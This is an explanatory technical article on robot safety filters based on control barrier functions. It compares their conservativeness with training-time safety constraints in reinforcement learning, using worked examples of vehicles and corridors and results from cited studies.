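# Conservativeness of external safety filters compared with training-time constraints

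## Safety filters, training-time constraints and how conservativeness is measured

A safety filter is software that checks each command a robot's controller sends to the motors, passes the safe ones and changes the rest. Engineers add filters to controllers learned from experience because these can perform very well overall without being guaranteed safe at any particular moment. The filter can provide that guarantee, under stated assumptions about how the robot moves and how strongly wind, slopes or slippery floors can disturb it. If those assumptions are pessimistic, the filter also changes harmless commands. A robot whose controller was trained under milder assumptions may then run slower than it did in training, or stop altogether. How much performance is lost depends on what the filter forbids and which safety requirements the controller had to meet during training.

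Take a delivery robot crossing a warehouse. Its *state* is its position and speed together with the positions of the things around it. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the state into an *action*, in this case a velocity. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, a number its designers chose: perhaps a little for each metre of progress, a lot for arriving, and a deduction for each second spent. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counted for less:

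G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with the discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) argues that this is awkward for a physical machine because trial and error includes trying harmful actions, and because most training takes place in simulators that differ from the real world in ways nobody has fully measured.

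### From proposed action to executed action

At every control step, often dozens of times a second, the policy reads the state and outputs a *proposed action*. The filter checks this action, leaves it unchanged if it is safe, and replaces it if it is not. The action sent to the motors is the *executed action*, and the difference between the proposed and executed actions is the *correction*.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide a safety filter into a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback, which is a simple behaviour known to be safe, such as braking to a halt. The monitor passes an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards, though the fallback may never be used. The two main kinds of intervention, as listed in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), are replacement, where the fallback takes over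 completely, and projection, where the filter picks an allowed action close to the proposed one.

A robot can be unsafe before it touches anything. A drone flying at a wall too fast to turn, for example, will crash whatever it does next. Control theorists therefore work with the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which some allowed control can avoid failure forever. A *perfect filter* would intervene only when the proposed action would take the robot out of that set. For most robots, nobody can compute the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the standard grid-based calculation at about six continuous state variables, and a humanoid has dozens. Working filters instead use a smaller set that someone can compute and verify. A small set is easy to find, since a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, but a filter that restrictive is of little use.

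### The barrier condition and the nearest allowed action

The filters that researchers have studied most use a *control barrier function* (CBF). This is a function h of the state that is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. For the warehouse robot, h can be the clearance in metres between its edge and the nearest obstacle. The filter requires, at every moment,

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The clearance may shrink at a rate of at most α times the clearance that remains. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may close in at up to 1 m/s when it has 2 metres of clearance, up to 10 cm/s when it has 20 centimetres, and not at all when it has none. Guerrier and colleagues explain that the stricter condition dh/dt ≥ 0 isn't used because, although it would also keep the robot safe, it would never let the robot approach anything.

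The number α is the *barrier gain*. A small gain slows the robot a long way from the obstacle, and a large one lets it approach fast and brake late. Machines with inertia can need to slow early to avoid a collision, so a small gain does not necessarily make the filter too conservative. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot whose controller sets its acceleration rather than its velocity. With both of the filter's gains at 2 or below, 100 random trials at each speed limit produced no collisions. With both at 5 and a speed limit of 3 m/s, 82% of trials ended in a collision because braking that late required more deceleration than the motors could deliver. Some trials also ran into *infeasibility*, a state in which no allowed action meets all the filter's conditions. Kim therefore calls a barrier valid only once someone has checked that an allowed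 action always exists, and a candidate until then.

Many actions usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to the proposal. Finding it is a quadratic program: minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² over the allowed actions u, subject to the barrier condition. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, the condition is a single linear inequality a·u ≥ b, where a is the gradient of h (the direction in which clearance grows fastest) and b = −αh. With only one such inequality no solver is necessary. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the closed form:

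- if a·u_prop ≥ b, then u_exec = u_prop;
- otherwise u_exec = u_prop + (b − a·u_prop) a / ‖a‖².

For example, suppose a robot is at the origin and a pillar is ahead and to one side, so that the direction straight away from the pillar is a = (−0.6, −0.8). The clearance is 1 metre and the gain is 0.5 per second, so b = −0.5. The policy proposes the velocity (1.0, 0.5). Then a·u_prop = −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0, so the robot would approach the pillar at 1 m/s, twice the speed the filter allows. The correction is (−0.5 + 1.0) × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−0.3, −0.4), and the executed action is (0.7, 0.1). The filter removes only the excess approach speed, and the robot still moves sideways past the pillar at 0.5 m/s. With a gain of 1 per second, b would be −1.0 and the same proposal would pass without correction.

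### Four ways to constrain training

A *training-time constraint* is any safety requirement that designers impose while the policy is learning. The most common in the research literature is a budget on expected cost. Each step carries a cost c as well as a reward, for instance 1 whenever the robot is too close to a person and 0 otherwise, and training looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ ξ,

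where ξ is the budget, and the cost may have a discount factor of its own. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it as one of seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, and put its popularity down partly to convenience: cost has the same mathematical form as return, so an algorithm can fold the two into a single objective with a weight on the cost.

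If the designer fixes that weight in advance, the result is a plain penalty, which lowers the robot's reward for each violation but doesn't limit the number of violations. Kim calls policies trained this way "safety-informed", since a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. In Kim's simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, a policy trained with a barrier penalty collided in 15.6% of episodes, compared with 19.4% for the same training without it.

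A third method is to end the episode at the first violation. This needs no explicit penalty, because the robot loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the lost discounted reward can be as high as 100, so termination acts like a penalty that is larger when the run was going well.

The fourth method puts a filter inside the training loop. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the simulator carries out the result. Because the filter replaces certain actions before they take effect, the policy can learn its task without learning to stop proposing them. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows with the violation and with the size of the correction, which encourages the policy to propose actions the filter would allow unchanged.

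### Why the same written limit can bind differently

Suppose the rule for the warehouse robot is "stay at least half a metre from people". Written as a cost budget, it might allow an average of two steps per run inside that distance. A policy can meet the budget by coming too close for two steps in every run, or for twenty steps in one run out of ten. A barrier filter with the same half-metre limit permits no steps inside that distance, because its condition applies at every step of every run.

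Disturbances widen the difference. Suppose bumps in the floor typically shifted the robot by 2 centimetres during training. A policy can then pass people at 52 centimetres and almost never break the half-metre rule. The filter's designer has to cover the worst case and assumes shifts of up to 10 centimetres between checks, so the filter keeps the robot 60 centimetres away. Both the policy and the filter implement the rule correctly, but the filter will still correct the robot every time it passes somebody.

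Hsu and colleagues present two kinds of safety requirement. A robust requirement is that the state never enters the failure set under any sequence of disturbances within an assumed bound, while a probabilistic one allows a chance of at most δ of ever entering it. The two are equivalent only when δ is zero and the probability distribution covers the whole assumed range of disturbances. A limit on average cost does not bound the worst case or directly bound the probability of failure. Wachi and colleagues observe that requirements that must hold with certainty usually bring more safety and less reward than requirements on an average.

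A training-time constraint can also be stricter than a filter. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose the costs so that meeting a cumulative budget guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. Without discounting, the budget requires the expected number of unsafe steps per run to be at most δ. A policy can meet the limit on failure probability and still exceed this budget. Suppose δ is 5% and a robot that enters an unsafe state typically stays there for ten steps. The expected number of unsafe steps is then ten times the probability of entering such a state, so the policy may do so in at most 0.5% of runs, a tenth of what the designer specified. A trained policy can therefore be more cautious than its stated limit, and a filter added afterwards may have little to correct.

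### Measuring conservativeness

A filter is conservative to the extent that it refuses safe actions, which is hard to measure because it requires knowing which actions were safe. According to *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), an ideal filter would intervene only when every possible continuation after the proposed action is unsafe. Checking every continuation is impossible, so the paper's filter checks a random sample. About 225 samples are enough to say, with 99% confidence, that whenever the filter intervened, at most 5% of the continuations it could have drawn were safe. This guarantee depends on how the filter draws its samples, and a filter that rarely draws the safe continuations will still refuse some safe actions.

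Borquez and Fisac (2026) rank filters by conservativeness in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*. One filter is at least as conservative as another if it leaves at least as much safety margin for every action the policy might propose in every certified state. This definition orders filters but doesn't quantify how conservative each one is, and it can't rank two filters if each leaves more margin than the other in some states.

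Researchers measure conservativeness in several ways, which can disagree. One measure, the size of the permitted set, can be calculated without a policy. In the pillar example, suppose the robot can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction and is checked ten times a second. It can cover at most 20 centimetres between checks and can stop instantly at the next one, so with a metre of clearance every available velocity is safe. The filter with gain 0.5 still refuses 34% of these velocities, and the filter with gain 1 refuses 20%. This matters only if the policy sometimes proposes a refused velocity.

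The intervention rate, the share of time in which the filter is changing something, depends on the policy. A high rate can mean that the proposed actions are bad, not that the filter is too conservative. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) tests a filter on a system that a human pilot and an automatic assistant steer together, with faults deliberately introduced. The filter was active 67–100% of the time across the fault scenarios, but tracking error stayed within 14% of what the pilot achieved alone. In the scenario with a far too aggressive assistant, the filter turned a 77% increase in error into a 13% reduction.

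Correction size measures how far the filter moves the actions, usually summed over a run. The quadratic program makes each correction as small as possible but ignores the corrections needed later, so a slightly larger correction now may avoid a much larger one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds an estimate of future corrections to a barrier filter and reports about half the total correction effort of a conventional one over 100 collision-avoidance cases. Both filters enforce the same barrier condition, so neither permits more than the other by the first measure.

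Users notice a filter's conservativeness through lost return. Borquez and Fisac ran a simulated racing car for 60 laps with each of two barrier filters, one letting the barrier function h fall by at most 8% of its value per step and the other by up to 55%. Neither crashed. Laps averaged 31.4 seconds with the stricter filter and 30.4 with the looser one, so the stricter limit made the car about 3% slower without preventing any crashes. Then they made the track slippery without updating the filters. The car with the stricter filter still completed all 60 laps, while the one with the looser filter crashed in ten. Whether the added safety is worth an extra second per lap depends on how likely the track is to be slippery, which no measure of conservativeness takes into account.

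A fair comparison also has to hold the rate of missed dangers fixed, since a filter that refuses nothing will never refuse a safe action. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, do this in a task where a planner steers a ball through a small maze with one randomly placed block. The filters are learned classifiers that brake the ball when they classify a push as dangerous, and each has a threshold set to let through about 2% of dangerous pushes. Each filter's input is either the true simulator state or one of three compressed encodings of the camera images and the ball's motion.

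| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Runs stopped short | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| True simulator state | 26% | 22% | 74% |
| Planner's own encoding | 30% | 61% | 39% |
| Planner's encoding, trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoding | 16% | 22% | 72% |

Without a filter, 48% of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. The separate safety encoding refuses half as often as the other two encodings and roughly doubles the goals reached, although the version that ran with the planner refused slightly more, 19%. In the second row, a filter on the true state refuses 26% of safe actions, nearly as many as the 30% in the row below, yet reaches almost twice as many goals. Mootz and colleagues counted refusals on random pushes, whereas a planner heading for a goal proposes a particular few, and refusing those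 strands the ball. A refusal rate is therefore useful for comparing filters but predicts poorly how much of the task can still be completed.

### Restriction loss and mismatch loss

Even a direct measurement of lost return does not show what caused the loss, and the literature offers two explanations. Hsu and colleagues attribute it to the safe set, because a robot confined to one that is too small becomes inefficient or unable to do its job. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the policy, which can behave conservatively because it has no information about the barrier it runs under. Both causes can affect the same robot, and they require different remedies.

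Suppose the delivery robot can reach its goal through a gap between two shelves, for a return of 10, or by a detour, for a return of 8. The robot is 60 centimetres wide and the gap is 80, which leaves 10 on each side. The robot's steering error never exceeds 5 centimetres, so the gap is safe, but the filter allows for errors of up to 15 and blocks it. A policy trained without the filter drives to the gap and tries to go through. The filter blocks the action, and because the state has not changed, the policy outputs the same action again. The robot stays there until time runs out and gets a return of 0. A policy trained with the filter has had the gap blocked repeatedly during training, so it has learned to take the detour and gets 8.

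Of the 10 points lost by the first policy, 2 were lost the moment somebody installed the filter, because no policy can earn more than 8 under it. This is the *restriction loss*. The other 8 went because this particular policy had not learned its task under this particular filter. That is the *mismatch loss*. The two names are this reference's own, as the field has no settled terms for them. In general, write J\*(safe) for the best return of any policy that stays within the maximal safe set, J\*(F) for the best return of any policy running under filter F, and J(π, F) for the return of the deployed policy π under that filter. Then

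restriction loss = J\*(safe) − J\*(F) = 10 − 8 = 2

mismatch loss = J\*(F) − J(π, F) = 8 − 0 = 8.

The first term counts only safe policies, so blocking a high-reward but unsafe shortcut adds no loss. A perfect filter has no restriction loss, though a policy can still be badly matched to it.

Retraining under the filter can recover the 8 points but not the other 2. Reducing the assumed steering error from 15 centimetres to 8 would reopen the gap and recover all 10 points without retraining, provided the robot's error never exceeds 8 centimetres. In experiments, the two best values are unknown, so researchers use the values of the best policies they managed to train. The estimated loss can then be negative, most easily when the unfiltered policy was poor. For example, Borquez and Fisac's racing car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with one.

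The restriction loss is the easier of the two losses to overlook. A robot that trains and works under the same over-cautious filter scores 8 both in training and in the warehouse, so comparing the two scores shows no loss.

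## A vehicle braking before a wall: what each robustness margin costs

Restriction loss is hard to measure on most robots because nobody knows the maximal safe set. For a vehicle driving straight at a wall, that set has a simple formula, so the loss from each margin is easy to calculate.

A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. It misses the wall if that is no more than the remaining distance p, which gives the largest safe speed:

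v = √(2ap).

With maximum braking of 5 m/s² and 10 metres to go, the highest speed at which the vehicle can still stop in time is √(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s. At any higher speed, it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Kim derives the same limit.

A perfect filter would allow 10 m/s at 10 metres. The designer of a real filter doesn't know the braking, the distance or the timing exactly, and puts in a pessimistic value for each:

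- The tyres may be worn, so the designer assumes braking of 4 m/s². The limit falls to √(2 × 4 × 10) = 8.94 m/s.
- The position estimate may be off by a metre, so only 9 metres count. The limit falls to √72 = 8.49 m/s.
- A command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the brakes, and the vehicle covers another 0.1v metres in that time. The condition becomes 0.1v + v²/8 ≤ 9, and the limit falls to 8.09 m/s.

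The same margins cost different amounts at different distances:

| Distance to wall | No margin | Weaker braking | Plus position error | Plus delay | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 22.36 m/s | 20.00 m/s | 19.80 m/s | 19.40 m/s | 13% |
| 10 m | 10.00 m/s | 8.94 m/s | 8.49 m/s | 8.09 m/s | 19% |
| 2 m | 4.47 m/s | 4.00 m/s | 2.83 m/s | 2.46 m/s | 45% |

Allowing for one metre of position error uses up 2% of the braking distance when the wall is 50 metres away, but half of it when the wall is 2 metres away. A filter that drivers would barely notice on an open road can therefore seriously restrict a vehicle in a warehouse aisle.

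### Why separate worst cases add up

At 10 metres, the weaker braking on its own would lower the permitted speed by 1.06 m/s, the position error by 0.51 m/s and the delay by 0.49 m/s. Together, the three margins lower it by 1.91 m/s, nearly the sum of the separate reductions, 2.06 m/s. The reductions accumulate because a guarantee has to hold even when all three errors reach their limits at once. If each error independently reached its limit in 1% of approaches, all three would do so together in one approach in a million, and in the rest the vehicle would be slower than necessary. With good brakes, an exact position and an immediate response, a vehicle that brakes from 8.09 m/s stops almost 3.5 metres before the wall.

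A designer who needs to cover only 99% of approaches could combine the margins less conservatively. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, and each limit is a 99th percentile, the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of the squared losses, which gives a loss of about 1.3 m/s instead of 1.9. This rule doesn't hold when the errors share a cause. On a wet floor, for example, the brakes grip less and the wheels slip, so a robot that estimates its position by counting wheel turns gets the position wrong just when it needs more room to stop.

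### A steady push and the narrowest corridor

Barrier filters usually represent uncertainty as a disturbance of limited size. Take a robot that sets its velocity directly and has no inertia. It commands a speed v towards a wall at distance p, and a slope or a draught adds a further speed w of at most d in either direction. With h = p, the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes −v − w ≥ −αp. It has to hold for every possible w, so the designer puts in the worst one, w = d:

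v ≤ αp − d.

With α = 1 per second and d = 0.2 m/s, the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s instead of 1 m/s when it is 1 m from the wall. At 0.2 m it may not approach at all, and any closer it has to back away. This 0.2 m distance, d/α, is the *standoff*.

Now put a wall on each side, with clearances p₁ and p₂, and let v be the robot's speed towards the first wall. The filter requires v ≤ αp₁ − d for that wall and −v ≤ αp₂ − d for the other. Adding the two inequalities gives

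p₁ + p₂ ≥ 2d/α,

so the narrowest corridor the filter can handle has 0.4 metres of total clearance. Suppose the robot is in the middle of a corridor with 0.3 metres, 15 centimetres on each side. The condition for the left wall requires it to move right at 5 cm/s or more, and the condition for the right wall requires it to move left at 5 cm/s or more. No action satisfies both, and even standing still breaks the rules.

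Yet the robot could pass through safely. To avoid hitting a wall, it only has to drive against the disturbance at 0.2 m/s when it is about to touch. If the filter checks ten times a second, the disturbance can move the robot 2 centimetres between checks, so a few centimetres of clearance on each side would be enough. The filter blocks the corridor because it applies the full worst case at every distance, even where the robot has plenty of time to react. This is pure restriction loss, and it can go unnoticed. Kim notes that a path planner that tests routes with the barrier condition may report that no route exists when there is a collision-free one.

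The tightened rule is a simple robust barrier. Jankovic (2018), in *Robust control barrier functions for constrained stabilization of nonlinear systems*, treats a much wider class of systems, in which the effect of a disturbance can vary with the state. If a unit of disturbance can reduce dh/dt by at most b(x) in state x, the robust condition is

(dh/dt without disturbance) − b(x)d ≥ −αh.

For the robot and the wall, b is 1 everywhere.

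A policy could instead be trained to satisfy the same barrier constraint for only 99% of disturbances, which the simulator draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. The 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.116 m/s, so the policy needs about 0.12 metres of standoff and 0.23 metres of total clearance. Its training constraint therefore allows it to enter the 0.3-metre corridor, but once it is inside, no action satisfies the filter. The robot, barrier and gain are the same in both cases, and only the assumed disturbance differs. The filter assumes 0.2 m/s, which is four standard deviations, and a normal disturbance exceeds that in one direction about once in 30,000 draws.

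### Choosing the barrier gain

Raising α shrinks the standoff. With α = 5 per second, the narrowest corridor needs only 8 centimetres of clearance. A higher α adds little risk for a robot that sets its velocity directly. Kim simulated such a robot among fixed obstacles with gains from 1 to 5 and recorded no collisions. A naive rule, which only forbade the next step from ending inside an obstacle, did equally well. Slowing down early did not make the robot safer because there was no inertia or disturbance.

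A vehicle with inertia that follows the limit v = αp, where p is its distance from the wall, must decelerate at α times its speed, or α²p. If it can brake at 5 m/s² and may start from 10 metres away, α can be at most √(5/10) = 0.71 per second. The filter then allows 7.1 m/s at 10 metres, where 10 m/s would be safe, and 1.8 m/s at 2.5 metres, where 5 m/s would be safe. Even the best constant gain therefore reduces the allowed speed by 29% at 10 metres and 65% at 2.5 metres, before any margin for disturbances. The loss is larger near the wall because the safe speed is proportional to the square root of the distance, while the filter's limit is proportional to the distance itself.

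A larger gain recovers speed by relying on harder braking than the vehicle can deliver. With α = 1.2, the filter permits 12 m/s at 10 metres from the wall. Braking at its full 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 14.4 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall at 6.6 m/s.

For Kim's acceleration-controlled robot, which also brakes at up to 5 m/s², the right gain depends on speed. With both filter gains set to 3, no trial ended in a collision at a speed limit of 1 m/s, but 31% did at 2 m/s. The naive rule, harmless on the robot without inertia, led to collisions in 87–93% of trials at every speed limit. Kim warns that a hundred trials without a collision don't prove that a gain is valid.

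It helps to separate the size of the safe set from the speed at which a system may approach its edge. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, do so for linear systems. Their method starts from a set inside which the system can always remain, and defines h as 1 at the centre and 0 on the edge. At each time step k the filter then requires

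h(k+1) ≥ (1 − s)h(k), with s between 0 and 1.

At s = 1, the filter only stops the system from leaving the set. At s = 0.05, the system may use at most 5% of its remaining margin per step, so the filter intervenes early and gently. In a simulation of a car at 30 km/h with a constant unsafe steering command, s = 0.05 produced an earlier and smoother correction than s = 0.1.

The parameter s is easy to adjust, but its values don't transfer between machines. The simulated car's filter ran every 50 milliseconds, so s = 0.05 corresponds to a barrier gain of about 1 per second. Wabersich and colleagues also tested the method on an electric motor, with a filter that ran every 150 microseconds. Their most cautious setting for the motor, s = 0.2, corresponds to a gain of about 1,500 per second.

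Changing s also cannot undo a pessimistic assumption about disturbances. One version of the filter can bring the system back after a disturbance has pushed it out of the safe set. Wabersich and colleagues point out that designing it for a larger disturbance widens the region from which it can recover but shrinks the set it certifies as safe. The states removed from that set stay forbidden even at s = 1.

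### Allowing the boundary to give way

A robust barrier keeps the system within the original boundary under every disturbance up to d. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) instead analyzes how far past the boundary a disturbance can push the system. A system is *input-to-state safe* if it always stays within a slightly larger set, which shrinks to the original set as the disturbance goes to zero.

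Without the margin, the robot approaches the wall at v = αp. The worst disturbance then gives dp/dt = −αp − d, and p never falls below −d/α. The robot can therefore cross the boundary by up to 20 centimetres, the same distance as the standoff that the margin leaves unused. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio of disturbance to gain for the joint-speed limits of a robot arm and a humanoid.

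Not every safe controller has this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u, where x must stay at or below 2. With u = 0, x decays towards zero, so this controller is safe. But adding a constant disturbance of 1 to u at x = 2 makes x grow, at first at a rate of −2 + 4 = 2, and then without limit. If the controller applies u = −x² instead, x can never exceed 2 + d²/4, which is 2.25 for the same disturbance.

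Their general remedy is an extra term that pushes the system inwards. In the notation of later work, the condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −αh + g²/ε,

where g is the strength with which the control acts on h, and ε sets the size of the margin. A small ε means a large margin. The system is then certain to keep h ≥ −εd²/(4α). For the robot and the wall, g is 1, and ε = 10 subtracts 0.1 m/s from the allowed speed. The standoff falls from 20 centimetres to 10, and the 0.3-metre corridor opens. In exchange, a sustained worst-case disturbance can carry the robot up to 10 centimetres past the boundary.

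The robot can't move 10 centimetres into a brick wall, so the designer has to draw the boundary 10 centimetres in front of it. That returns the robot to a 20-centimetre standoff, and it again can't pass through the corridor. Input-to-state safety creates no extra room by itself. It is most useful where the boundary already has some slack, as with the recommended distance between two cars.

### A margin that fades with distance

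The corridor problem came from applying the full margin everywhere. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) let ε grow with h, for instance as ε₀e^(λh), so the margin is largest at the boundary and shrinks with distance from it.

With ε₀ = 5 and λ = 5 per metre, the corridor robot's margin is 0.2 m/s at the wall, 0.094 m/s at 15 centimetres and practically zero at a metre. In the middle of the 0.3-metre corridor, the robot may now move towards either wall at up to 5.6 cm/s, so it can stand still or drive forwards. The standoff falls from 20 centimetres to 11, about the same as for the policy trained at the 99th percentile. The robot still can't touch the wall, because at p = 0 the filter makes it retreat at 0.2 m/s, enough to cancel the worst disturbance. Most of the loss was therefore unnecessary in this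 idealised case, which assumes continuous checks and an instant response.

Alan and colleagues tested constant and fading margins in a detailed simulation of a heavy truck following a vehicle that brakes from 15 m/s to a stop. With the constant margin, the truck came closer than the required distance at ε = 2.5. At ε = 1.5 it stayed safe but left a much larger gap when both vehicles were cruising, which the researchers note would invite other drivers to cut in. The fading margin kept the truck safe without the large gap.

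Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, drove a real truck without a trailer at 16 m/s behind a lead vehicle. Each run used the same recorded hard braking manoeuvre. The quantity h is the actual gap minus the required gap, which depends on both vehicles' speeds. A filter with no margin kept h above zero in simulation, but failed consistently on the road because the truck took time to carry out its braking commands. Commanded and actual acceleration differed by up to about 4 m/s², so the designers assumed a disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s². They then tested several margins, with three runs for each. The extra gap is measured at cruising speed, relative to an intended gap of 25 metres.

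| Margin | Extra gap | Smallest h in the tests | Guaranteed minimum of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ε = 0.8 | 25.4 m | 22.1 m | −40.5 m |
| Constant, ε = 4 | 4.7 m | 1.0 m | −202.5 m |
| Constant, ε = 5 | 3.5 m | −0.5 m | −253.1 m |
| Fading, ε₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.4 | 4.7 m | 0.4 m | −4.4 m |
| Fading, ε₀ = 0.8, λ = 0.25 | 4.3 m | 0.8 m | −7.0 m |
| Fading, ε₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 | 2.2 m | −1.3 m | −3.8 m |

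The strongest constant margin doubled the gap, but its guarantee still didn't rule out a collision, since it allowed a 40-metre shortfall and a truck with a 25-metre gap would crash before falling that far short. The constant margin with ε = 4 performed about as well as the fading margins that passed, but the fading margin improved the guarantee from −202.5 metres to −4.4 metres at the same extra gap. Even −4.4 metres doesn't rule out a crash, because the required gap at a standstill is only 2 metres. The guarantee was also a poor predictor of test results, since the setting with the best guarantee, −3.8 metres, failed to keep the required distance.

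The guarantees are so loose largely because the delay makes the truck brake too little only for a moment after each new command, while the formula allows braking to fall short by 4.5 m/s² for as long as has the worst effect. For the vehicle at the start of this section, a 0.1-second delay lowered the safe speed by 0.4 m/s. During that 0.1 seconds, a command to brake at 5 m/s² produces no braking, so the same delay treated as a bounded disturbance has a size of 5 m/s². If that disturbance could last forever, the vehicle would have no brakes and no approach speed would be safe.

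### When the margin exceeds the actuators

A large margin can require more control input than the system allows. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (Li, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2026) gives the example of a small system whose control input must stay between −15 and 15. One of the fading margins tested, with ε₀ = e⁻⁴, requires an extra input of about 55 at the boundary.

They derive the smallest ε that the actuators can support in each state. For the corridor robot, the margin 1/ε can't exceed αp plus the robot's top speed in reverse. If ε is below this minimum at any state in the safe set, the filter has no permitted action there. If the barrier condition can't be met even without a margin, no choice of ε helps.

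Li and colleagues then use the limit to choose a margin for a simulated car that can brake at 6 m/s² and follows a vehicle braking at 4 m/s². At the boundary, their margin is about an eleventh of the hand-tuned one. The hand-tuned controller sometimes required more acceleration than the car could deliver, so part of its stronger margin was unachievable. Clipping its commands to the car's limits fixed this, but the car still kept a much larger gap and was slower to match the other vehicle's speed. The calculated margin gave the smallest gap of the four controllers tested and stayed within the limits throughout. However, a weaker margin gives a weaker guarantee, because the permitted excess εd²/(4α) grows with ε.

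### Conditions missing from training

The argument for the worst-case filter depends on what happens when conditions change, though the filter has looked wasteful so far compared with a policy trained on typical disturbances. Muraccioli and colleagues argue that safety learned in training is statistical and weakens when a robot meets conditions unlike those in the simulator, and that adding a new constraint requires retraining.

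Suppose the corridor robot moves to a building where the floor slopes and adds a steady 0.15 m/s towards one wall. In training, the disturbance reached this value about once in 740 steps, and almost never twice in a row, because the simulator drew a new value at every step. The policy allows for only 0.116 m/s, so if the robot drives as close to the wall as the training constraint permits, it hits the wall. Under the robust filter, it stops 5 centimetres away. With the fading margin, it stops about 3 centimetres away, so the robot is still protected even though this margin is relaxed at a distance.

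The filters' protection is limited too, because both assume that a disturbance adds at most 0.2 m/s, and a slope that added 0.25 m/s would defeat them. But an engineer can compare that bound with a measurement of the floor and change it without retraining the policy. The policy's own allowance depends on the disturbances the simulator happened to generate, and nobody can read it from the network's weights.

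This argument justifies a bound that covers plausible new conditions, but not treating a brief delay as a permanent loss of braking or applying the full margin a metre from the wall. The bound also doesn't have to stay fixed. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) describes a controller that estimates the disturbance while the system runs and compensates for the estimate instead of the worst case.

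## A vehicle with an unknown drift: adaptive barriers and learned error bounds

An estimate can replace part of a worst-case margin only if the filter also has a limit on how wrong the estimate might be. A robot with a steady drift shows how much that limit matters. The robot commands a speed v towards a wall at distance p, and a slope adds a constant drift θ:

dp/dt = −v + θ.

A positive drift θ carries the robot away from the wall. The designer knows only that θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s. With h = p and α = 1 per second, the barrier condition becomes v ≤ p + θ, and a robust filter must use the lowest θ that is still possible. Suppose the true drift is 0.2 m/s.

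| Drift the filter allows for | Speed allowed at 1 m | Time from 3 m to 1 m | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 s | 0.7 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.1 m |
| Exactly 0.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.1 s | 0 m |

Not knowing the drift θ lowers the speed the filter allows by 0.7 m/s at a distance of 1 metre. Narrowing the range of θ to 0.1–0.3 recovers 0.6 m/s of that, so an exact estimate of θ is unnecessary as long as the bad values are ruled out.

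### A barrier that may never fall

Adaptive control is the branch of control theory in which a controller updates its estimates of unknown quantities as it runs. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, brought it to barrier filters. Their adaptive CBF uses the current estimate θ̂ in place of the true drift, but it also drops the term αh, so the condition is that h must not decrease at all according to the estimate. For the robot this means

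v ≤ θ̂.

If the estimate is 0, the filter prevents the robot from approaching the wall, however far away it is. Even a perfect estimate of 0.2 allows only 0.2 m/s, which cancels the drift and leaves the robot where it is. An ordinary barrier filter with the same knowledge would allow 1.2 m/s at 1 metre from the wall.

The reason for such a strict condition lies in the proof. Taylor and Ames track a combined quantity,

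C = h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ),

where γ is the *adaptation gain*, which sets how fast the estimate moves. If C starts at or above zero and never falls, h stays at or above zero too. An ordinary barrier condition would let C fall at a rate of αC, but nobody can calculate C without knowing the true θ. Putting αh in its place doesn't work, because h is larger than C and so permits too fast a fall. Taylor and Ames give a counterexample, a one-dimensional system that must stay between −1 and 1. Under the relaxed condition, it settles into a cycle that repeatedly crosses the limits.

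The update rule also involves less learning than the word "adaptive" suggests, because for this robot it lowers θ̂ at a constant rate γ regardless of the sensor readings. The estimate therefore drifts towards values that make the wall more dangerous, and Taylor and Ames point out that it need not converge to the true value or even stay bounded.

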